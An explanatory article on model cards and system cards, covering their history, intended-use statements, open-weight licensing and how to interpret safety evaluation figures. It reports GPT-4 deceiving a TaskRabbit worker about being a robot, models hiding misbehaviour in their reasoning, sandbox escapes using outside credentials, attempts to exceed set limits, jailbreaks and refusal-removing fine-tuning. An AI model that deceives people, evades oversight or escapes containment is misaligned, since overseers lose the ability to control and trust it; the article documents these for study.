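# Model cards and system cards as AI safety documents

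## What model cards and system cards are

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to state what the model is for, how the developer tested it and what its limitations and risks are. A system card is a longer document that also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the model card in 2018. They had in mind small models that did one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. Developers of large general-purpose models have since made the model card their main public account of what a new model can do, what harm it might help to cause and what they have done about it.

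### The 2018 proposal

Makers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, listing how it performs under different test conditions. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that machine-learning developers supplied nothing comparable. (They presented the paper in Atlanta in January 2019, so citations give either year.) A developer would train a model for a narrow task on whatever data it had. Somebody else would then use the model in a hospital, a school, a hiring process or a police force, without any way to know how it would behave there. Errors were discovered afterwards, often by the people they harmed. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned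 women.

The remedy proposed in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was a record of one or two pages under nine headings. The table lists the headings in order, with the entries from the paper's example card for a smile detector.

| Heading | What the developer should state | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Who built the model and when; its version, type and license; where to send questions | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; an image-recognition network first trained on faces, then trained further on smiles |
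| Intended Use | Main uses and users; uses that are out of scope | Cartoon effects, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; not suitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may change performance; which of these the results cover, and why | Relevant: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting, humidity. Covered: gender and age |
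| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, any processing | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs; chosen as a proof of concept |
| Training Data | The same detail where possible, otherwise a basic outline | Training portion of CelebA |
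| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks and who bears them, steps taken to reduce them | Faces belong to public figures; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups, further tests needed | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or female |

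The Intended Use section of a model card most directly addresses reuse in untested settings. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" bases this section on warning labels for food and toys, and asks developers to name related uses that people might be tempted to try. For the smile detector, that use is reading emotion. The people who labeled the photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt, so an employer who ran the model on job interviews to gauge enthusiasm would be trying to measure something the labels don't record.

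Under the Factors heading, the developer must list the conditions likely to matter and, separately, those it actually reports on. Readers can compare the two lists to see what was not tested. The smile detector's first list includes race and skin type, but its second omits them because the dataset had no labels for them.

The smile detector's errors help show why results should be reported by group. At the threshold that Mitchell and colleagues used, the four error rates lay between 0.04 and 0.14, but the false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed their real smiles more often. The researchers concluded that the detector might suit an app that looks for fun moments in a photo album but might be a poor choice for a diverse audience.

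An average hides this kind of failure when the affected group is small. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 photographs as smiling. It is wrong about 45 of the 900 that show younger people and 30 of the 100 that show older men. The overall false discovery rate is 7.5%, but the rate for older men is 30%.

Splitting the results by one trait at a time can hide a failure too. The paper illustrates this with a 1976 case in which a court rejected a discrimination claim by Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women against General Motors, reasoning that the company hired plenty of women and Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in the factories. The paper therefore calls for results on combinations of traits, such as age together with gender.

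The paper's other example card compares two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by version 5 its developers had made the performance more even. Anyone who used one version while relying on the results for the other would be misled, so the paper recommends updating the card with every release.

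"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and says standards are unlikely to become strict enough soon to prevent misleading cards. It recommends using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards. It also allows developers to withhold details of proprietary data under the Training Data heading and of private training techniques under Model Details.

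### Checkpoints, fine-tuning, safeguards and open weights

Cards for current models use some terms that the smile detector's card did not need. In practice, a model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, and a checkpoint is a copy of the file saved at one point during training. Checkpoints that share a product name can behave quite differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on that model from early March to late June 2024, with access to snapshots from different stages of training.

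Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the usual sequence for a language model. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then fine-tuned it on human judgments of its answers so that it would follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

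A safeguard is any measure that limits the harm a model can do. Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts a safeguard in its weights. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's system card for an image generator, describes filters for written requests, separate filters for pictures that users upload, and a final check on the generated image before the user sees it. Monitoring accounts for signs of abuse is another safeguard outside the model.

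The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the parameters, run them and modify them. A closed model stays under the developer's control, and the public uses it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its refusal training, which further fine-tuning can alter, but not the filters and monitoring, because those safeguards run on the developer's servers.

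### From model card to system card

Sites that host models for download made model cards routine. On Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, the model card is the README file in the model's repository. Whoever uploads the model writes the card, and it is the first text a visitor sees.

For companies with large products, documenting a single model turned out not to be enough. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype "System Card" for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why with the example of an image classifier, which may help one system flag harmful content and another recommend posts. A card for the classifier alone would not fully describe either system. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed an overview of a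 system's components, how they interact and how they use people's data.

Meta wanted to explain a product to the people who use it. It also named two difficulties that these cards still face. Systems change constantly, so a card goes out of date, and a very detailed card can help an attacker.

OpenAI gave system cards their safety content. Its first system card was for DALL·E 2, an image generator that it began previewing in April 2022, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) shows. The document was titled "Risks and Limitations", but OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) calls it a system card. Before the preview, OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" the model, which means attacking it to find its flaws. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only,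 and that OpenAI did so, at first giving about 400 people access for non-commercial use.

OpenAI also published some of the failures in "Risks and Limitations", including the model's biased pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. Vox added that OpenAI's researchers had tried to filter sexual material out of the training data and found that the filtered model drew fewer women overall. This is still close to what Mitchell and her colleagues had asked for, since the main worry is how a model treats different groups. But the method had changed, with outsiders trying to make the model fail before release.

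The GPT-4 card, from March 2023, went much further. In a footnote, OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration and said its analysis often covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, and the card listed twelve areas of risk. These included unequal treatment of groups, which had been the central concern in 2018, as well as weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". The last three brought with them dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm.

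Testers put a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours and without loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors, especially the longer ones, and the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for weapons. Outside cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building working attacks on them.

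The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own.

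That finding covers only early versions of GPT-4, which ARC could not fine-tune and the public never used. The released version was better at some of the tasks that had limited the earlier ones, such as solving problems and handling long texts. OpenAI acknowledged this, and wrote that a reliable judgment of the released model would require ARC to test that model and do its own fine-tuning.

The document's role in a release had also changed by then. Mitchell and colleagues expected a card to accompany a model after a review had found that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. A system card like GPT-4's contains much of that review. Outsiders can therefore challenge the evidence for releasing a model, or at least the part the developer chooses to publish. Developers have since publicly committed to publishing such cards.

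The documents have also grown much longer. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company described as its most capable to date, on April 7, 2026. The card was 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Anthropic chose to give only selected companies access to the model, so most people who read the card could not try the model themselves.

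A card may change after publication, so it helps to note the revision when quoting one. Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview card in several places one day after publishing it. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from Claude Opus 4.6, and it revised its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report.

### Documents that resemble a card

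Developers publish several other documents about their models, sometimes on the same day or in the same file, and news reports do not always distinguish between them.

A technical report describes how a model works and how well it performs, mainly for other researchers. It can include the model's system card, as the GPT-4 technical report does after its appendix (OpenAI, 2023).

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for its models in general. It sets capability thresholds in advance and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and the company's card for GPT-4o reports on the evaluation of that one model under the framework.

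A risk report assesses how much danger remains once a developer's safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview and has the same date as the model's system card.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its writer has to defend that conclusion, whereas the writer of a card can list test results without drawing one.

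An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, and it binds users only if a contract or license requires them to follow it. It is easy to confuse with the Intended Use section of a card, where the developer describes what it built the model for. OpenAI's web page for *DALL·E 2* had separate links to the model's risks and limitations and to its content policy, which barred violent, adult and political images, among others.

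## Intended use and uses ruled out

A statement of intended use names a model's users and tasks, which helps to frame the statistics in the rest of the card, as Mitchell and colleagues noted. One of their examples is a model that recognizes plants, which a developer might build for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest. Suppose its card reports 95% accuracy on photographs taken in Oregon. That figure shows roughly how well the model does its job if it was built for the Pacific Northwest, but it covers only a small part of the job if the model was built for the whole world, and a botanist in Kenya would learn very little from it.

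Mitchell and colleagues suggested describing out-of-scope uses with wording such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads). A user can check a text against that limit before running the model.

### The wording in three current documents

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the card for a closed model, describes the model as "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises". Its three examples of use are coding, "multi-week enterprise processes" and agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself. This excludes nobody, since anyone who runs the model is a user. For acceptable uses, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which describes the intended users and uses in the same words and then refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3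 Flash Model Card*, which has results from December 2025. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind had said it hoped that more information about intended uses would help developers build responsible applications. The three examples and the linked cards give little help to a developer who wants to know whether Gemini 3.6 Flash suits a particular product.

The card for an open-weight model, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, has a longer list of uses, including marketing copy, customer service chatbots, summaries of research papers and tools for learning a language. Google DeepMind describes these as uses it considered, and warns that the list "is not comprehensive". It names no out-of-scope uses, and it encourages developers to add safeguards that fit their products. In its *Intended Use Statement* for the Gemma family, Google says that Gemma is "not intended for any specific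 use case". Yet on the same page it suggests products that tutor schoolchildren in mathematics or generate reports from medical data, and makes users responsible for deploying them safely.

OpenAI was more specific in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces an open-weight model with one job, labeling content. According to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*, the model reads a developer's guidelines each time it processes a request, so the developer can revise them as needs change. OpenAI recommends it where the subject is too nuanced for smaller classifiers, where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk, or where clear explanations matter more than speed. A website operator can compare these conditions with its own situation. For example, an operator that must screen every message instantly can see that it should probably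 use something else.

### Why a general-purpose card can vouch for few uses

The vagueness of the Gemini and Gemma statements is partly a matter of drafting, but better drafting would not remove the underlying difficulty, which takes the form of a short argument:

1. An evaluation supports a claim only for the uses it sampled.
2. A general-purpose model has no bounded set of uses.
3. Therefore its card cannot vouch for most of them.

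The claim about sampling is too strict if taken literally, because every test uses a sample and its results carry over to sufficiently similar cases. Otherwise the smile detector's error rates would apply only to the celebrity photographs in its test set. A developer can therefore make claims about an untested use, but it needs a reason to think the use resembles the test.

A test score can be a poor guide to how a model will perform in use, even when only the language differs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how two open-weight models scored on a multiple-subject exam professionally translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 84.6% in French and 62.4% in Yoruba, with an average of 81.3% across all 14 languages. Anyone who relied on the French score or the average would badly overestimate how well the model performs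 for a Yoruba-speaking user.

Google comes close to conceding that the set of uses has no boundary when it says Gemma has no specific use. Combinations make the problem worse. OpenAI writes that open models may be especially valuable in global health, and its card has scores for health conversations and for Yoruba, but none for health conversations in Yoruba. A developer testing every combination of 14 languages, 20 occupations and 5 kinds of user would need 1,400 sets of results, and connecting the model to new tools would add more.

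However, people may use a model in far fewer ways than they could. A developer that hosts its own model can study the requests it receives and build tests to match. OpenAI has done something like this with its "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations meant to be more representative of real traffic than its older tests. Such tests might cover most actual use of a hosted model, even though they cover very few of its possible uses. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do on their own machines, so it has much less information for designing tests. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, since a hospital may account for a tiny share of requests even though its patients depend on the answers.

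So we can still draw the weaker conclusion that a card can give assurance about uses that resemble its tests. Those might be a large share of actual use for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot know how large the share is.

### Testing by type of harm

Developers can reply that they do not need to list every use, because they can list the harms they want to prevent and test for those. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 for sexual content involving children, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. It reports "minimal policy violations" in the card but gives no figures. OpenAI tests for similar content and, under its safety framework, also tracks three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

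This works well for harms that do not depend on the setting. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous whether they come from a homework helper or a coding tool, so testers can ask for them directly. If skilled testers try hard and still can't get anything useful from the model, most other people probably can't either, whatever product they use.

A safety score depends on which requests the testers choose. The gpt-oss card reports two sets of scores for requests for help with illicit, non-violent activity. On OpenAI's standard questions, gpt-oss-120b avoided an unsafe answer every time. On the Production Benchmarks, which use longer and less straightforward conversations, it did so only 69.2% of the time. OpenAI designed these benchmarks to be harder and expected lower scores, so the second score doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Still, a reader who saw only the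 perfect score would have had no reason to expect unsafe answers in about three in ten of the harder conversations.

Other harms exist only in a particular setting. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b factual questions from the SimpleQA test without web access, and the model answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. A novelist looking for ideas may not care about that error rate, but it would be alarming in a tool that a nurse uses to look up doses. Testing for a type of harm can measure how often the model is wrong, but someone who knows how the model will be used has to decide how much each error matters.

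### The gpt-oss model card

OpenAI published the gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI had been publishing system cards for more than three years, but it called the document released with these models a model card. It explained that the models would become part of many different systems, "created and maintained by a wide range of stakeholders". OpenAI could describe the models, but not the filters, monitoring and product design that other companies would put around them.

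OpenAI built some safeguards into the gpt-oss weights by removing certain hazardous material from the training data, especially on biosecurity, and training the models to refuse harmful requests. It warns in the card that some companies will need extra safeguards to match the protection built into its own products. For example, heise online describes a moderation system that developers can use with OpenAI's hosted models to cut off a conversation as it goes wrong. A company that runs gpt-oss must supply something similar itself, and gpt-oss-safeguard could be one component.

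The company must also write the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a hierarchy in which the system message comes first, then the developer's message, then the user's. This lets both the hosting company and the app's developer set limits that users should not be able to override. But the models are worse at keeping to these limits than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. In one test, a user tried to make the model grant access without meeting a condition in the system message. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may therefore be less able to use the system message to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It adds that developers can fine-tune the models against the jailbreaks they encounter, which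 effectively leaves another safeguard to them.

Developers who use the gpt-oss models also have to deal with the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. OpenAI had found that if training penalizes "bad thoughts" in this text, a model can learn to hide them and still misbehave. It therefore did not penalize them when training the gpt-oss models, so that developers could monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. As a result, the text may contain false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, and OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarize it before showing it to users.

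The card's discussion of health shows that a developer can report a good test result without intending the use it might suggest. On HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations with patients and health professionals, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as well as o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. OpenAI presents this as a benefit for places where cost and privacy limit access to AI. But it also warns that the models are no substitute for a doctor or nurse and are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness.

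OpenAI treated deliberate misuse differently. Because the company cannot add safeguards to copies of a model or withdraw them once the weights are public, it simulated an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and substantial computing power. It trained one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for hacking. It rewarded each version for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it further in its subject. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" capability threshold. Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11.

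Tests of fine-tuned models are much better evidence about misuse than a sentence forbidding it, but the card includes them for only two subjects. For harassment or extremist material, it has results only for the models as OpenAI released them, and an attacker could fine-tune the models for those uses too.

### What force a ruled-out use has

A developer that hosts a model can enforce its prohibitions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) for its own services prohibit fraud and political campaigning, among other uses. They also forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as employment, housing, medicine and migration. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow the company to use what customers type and receive to enforce its policies. If it finds a violation, it can close the account.

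OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss is two sentences long and requires only compliance with applicable law. OpenAI's rules for its hosted models prohibit automatically rejecting job applicants without human review, but a company that did this with gpt-oss would comply with the gpt-oss policy as long as local law allowed it.

Even such a short policy raises a legal question, because it seems to conflict with the models' license. The gpt-oss models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software license that lets people use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially. But OpenAI describes these rights on its help site as "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy". The conflict makes little practical difference here, because people have to obey the law anyway, but it would matter much more if the policy also banned lawful uses.

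Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such bans would probably fail. Section 2 of the Apache 2.0 license grants broad and irrevocable rights. Section 4 lists what people must do when they redistribute the work, such as including the license and marking any changes, and the researchers read that list as complete. They concede that Apache 2.0 does not expressly forbid restrictions on use, but argue that these sections leave no room for one. In addition, the Open Source Definition, the standard that licenses like Apache have to meet, prohibits discrimination against any field of activity, so a license that banned military or medical use would not qualify.

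(Chae and colleagues also cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 for the point that users need not accept the license. As they reprint it, section 9 is about warranties and liability. Their case against use restrictions can rest on sections 2 and 4.)

A developer might try to impose its policy separately, as a contract, but the user generally has to agree to the terms or at least have fair notice of them. An open-source license gives permission without requiring agreement, so downloading a model under Apache 2.0 does not show that anyone has accepted a separate policy. If the policy is only behind a link, US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce it against people who did not know about it. The researchers cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, a 2014 appeals court decision about terms on a website. Notice can also disappear when others republish a model. *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, by Kenan023214, removed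 OpenAI's policy file from a repository on Hugging Face.

The main example in the paper is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up about a fifth of the 500 popular models the researchers surveyed. Alibaba releases most of these under Apache 2.0 and a few under MIT, a similar license. It also has a Usage Policy on its website that restricts high-risk uses, among others, but neither the licenses nor the model cards mention it. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face therefore receives very broad permission to use it and no notice of the restrictions. The policy's penalties include warnings and removal, which seem better suited to accounts on Alibaba's own services than to copies of the model on other people's computers.

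None of the court decisions that Chae and colleagues cite is about an AI model, so they are predicting what courts would do. Their prediction is plausible, especially for a policy that nobody has shown to the user.

A custom license can avoid the conflict by including the restrictions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* make the company's Prohibited Use Policy part of the agreement and reserve a right to restrict usage, though Google would struggle to do that on machines it doesn't control. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a move to Apache 2.0, praising its "well-understood terms". If Chae and colleagues are right, Google gave up the contractual basis for its use restrictions with that move.

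The researchers' own solution is a revised Apache license with an acceptable use policy attached. The developer could end the license of anyone who seriously violated the policy. Since one document would contain both the permission and the restrictions, a user could hardly claim to have seen only the permission. But the license would no longer meet the Open Source Definition if the policy ruled out whole fields of use. The developer's copyright claim might also be weak, because copyright generally requires a human author. The researchers think model weights are unlikely to qualify, although no court has settled the matter. Their license therefore also covers "intellectual property or other rights", but a developer that turned out to have no such rights would have to rely on contract law.

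Even a sound license is difficult to enforce. Chae and colleagues accept that violations are hard to detect, that laws differ between countries, and that a developer may lack the resources to pursue violators. They propose measures that do not depend on a lawsuit. Hosting sites could require people to acknowledge the restrictions before downloading a model, and users could report obvious misuse. Sites could also give well-documented models more prominence and remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

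Asking users to acknowledge the terms before download looks the most useful of these, because it would also help show that they knew the terms and agreed to them. It would not reach someone who got a copy from a friend or another site, and removing a model from Hugging Face would not delete the copies people already have. Chae and colleagues leave open whether any combination of cards, policies and licenses reduces misuse, and suggest comparing misuse rates between models with more and less complete documentation.

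## What an evaluation result in a card tells the reader

A developer that cannot control how people use its model can still report how the model behaved in tests. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a closed language model that Anthropic released on September 22, 2026, covers harmful requests, over-refusal, bias, dangerous capabilities and alignment. Each type of test has its own units, and a high percentage is good in some types and bad in others.

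### The tests in the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Testers ask a model for help with things the developer forbids and measure the share of replies that contain nothing harmful. Anthropic calls this the harmless response rate. On single messages, Anthropic found a slightly lower rate for Opus 5.5 than for the previous model, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives the direction of these changes but not their size. gpt-oss-120b's score of 69.2% on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks is the same kind of rate.

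A model could get a perfect harmless response rate by refusing everything, so testers also measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model refuses. Opus 5.5 "rarely" over-refused, according to the summary. The two rates are most informative together. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. The model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (those useful to both defenders and attackers) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests less often than any other.

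Filters outside the model can block harmless requests too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Because this is a relative change, it could mean a fall from 100 blocks per 10,000 requests to 45, or from 1,000 to 450. The figure also doesn't show how many of the eliminated blocks had been mistakes.

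Bias tests measure differences in how a model treats groups of people or political positions. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card, gives separate results for political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public test. Many BBQ questions describe two people and ask which of them did something when the text doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Suppose a model gives that answer to 90 of 100 such questions and names a person in the other ten, eight times in line with a stereotype and twice against it. Its accuracy is 90%. The usual bias score takes the share of stereotyped answers among those ten (0.8), doubles it and subtracts 1, which gives 0.6, then multiplies by the error rate of 0.1. The result is 0.06, on a scale where zero means no lean either way. A model can score near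 zero because it is fair or because it rarely names anyone, so readers need both the accuracy and the bias score. The summary for Opus 5.5 gives only comparisons in words. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts, and slightly lower on election integrity, within the margin of error.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are easier to misread, because a high score means a more dangerous model. In CVE Rediscovery, one of Anthropic's cyber tests, a model tries to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others have already found and published. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them, or about 1,487, with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Anthropic could correctly say that Mythos 5.2 found 8.3 percentage points more, that it found 10.2% more, or that it missed 44% fewer.

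Anthropic uses its biology and chemistry test results to judge whether a model has reached either of two capability levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. For AI research, Anthropic looks at speed, and its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it could attribute to AI.

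Alignment tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Anthropic's main test is an automated behavioral audit, which puts the model in simulated situations and counts how often it deceives users, oversteps its instructions or misbehaves in other ways. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that the audit of Opus 5.5 covered about 2,000 scenarios. The model tried to get past limits set for it about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The attempts Anthropic confirmed were all of low severity, and the model reported them itself. Here too the reader needs a base rate, because a drop from 20 attempts to 3 and a drop from 400 to 60 are both 85%.

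In a narrower alignment test, Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. The 3.3% rate comes from a test that gave models a strong incentive to escape, so a customer with an ordinary task and an intact sandbox should expect a different rate.

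### What a reader needs to interpret a number

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests in *STREAM* (2025), after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities and included a three-page template for developers to fill in. Most of their recommendations would be useful for any test, as the 81.3% result on CVE Rediscovery illustrates.

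A reader first needs to know what threat the test addresses. Finding a vulnerability is one step in an attack, but people who repair software also do it routinely, and someone who finds a flaw may be unable to exploit it. A sample item would show how much help the model gets, which matters because searching a whole program for an unknown flaw is much harder than checking one function the tester has pointed to. Because these vulnerabilities were already public, the reader also needs to know whether the training data included descriptions of them. If it did, the model might be remembering the flaws instead of finding them.

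The sample size depends on the number of attempts at each item as well as the number of items, and testers may give the model several attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt. If testers allow ten independent attempts and count the item as solved when at least one succeeds, the chance rises to 89%. A developer could honestly report either number. The 20% figure is closer to what a casual user would see, while the 89% figure is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying could get.

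Grading matters most when answers are long. A program can check whether a model has named the right line of code, but a plan for a laboratory experiment needs a human expert or another model to judge it. The reader then needs to know who or what graded the answers, by what rules, and how often two graders agreed.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer trained without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide a capability. Disabling the safeguards for CVE Rediscovery served the same purpose.

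Without a human baseline, it's hard to say whether 81.3% is alarming. If professional security researchers with the same tools and a week to work would find 85% of the vulnerabilities, the model mainly makes their work cheaper, but if they would find only 10%, it can do something that very few people can.

A stated threshold would also help readers interpret a result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a biology result that Anthropic gives in working days, 8.4 for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2, and objects that Anthropic does not state what score would change its judgment. Readers can see that the number has almost doubled, but they can't tell whether it is close to a dangerous level. Even with a threshold, a result can be inconclusive. In a test of whether a model could run a covert influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range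 associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. These objections are sensible, but they would be more persuasive if Anthropic had raised them before seeing the score.

A score needs an estimate of its uncertainty. If each of 1,800 sandbox scenarios counts as one independent trial, the 95% confidence interval around Opus 5.5's score of 3.3% runs from roughly 2.5% to 4%. Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1% on the same test, well inside that interval, so the results don't justify ranking one above the other. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, scored 5.1%, which is probably a real difference. Small samples produce much wider intervals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded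 39 times out of 40 when asked to make every page of a web app load faster, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%.

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty in an evaluation result. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic says that small differences in benchmark scores no longer reliably match differences in real work.

STREAM concerns the test itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to report the circumstances around it: who they are, what they examined, their methods, their access to the model, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Most of the existing evaluation reports reviewed in the paper left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

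The nonprofit evaluator METR supplied some of this context for its test of Opus 5.5. METR (2026) states that it worked under an unpaid agreement, had 10 business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. It drafted the summary that appears in the card, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR also says it was studying the model's effect on AI research and did not try to establish whether the model has particular alignment properties. A reader who knew only that METR had tested Opus 5.5 might easily have assumed a much broader endorsement.

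### What no failures can prove

Developers sometimes report that a model never failed a safety test. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

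*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper 95% confidence bound. A quick approximation for large *n* is 3 divided by *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 139,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

A model that passes all 300 trials could still fail 10,000 times in a million requests. It might also never fail, because that figure is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result, not an estimate of the true rate.

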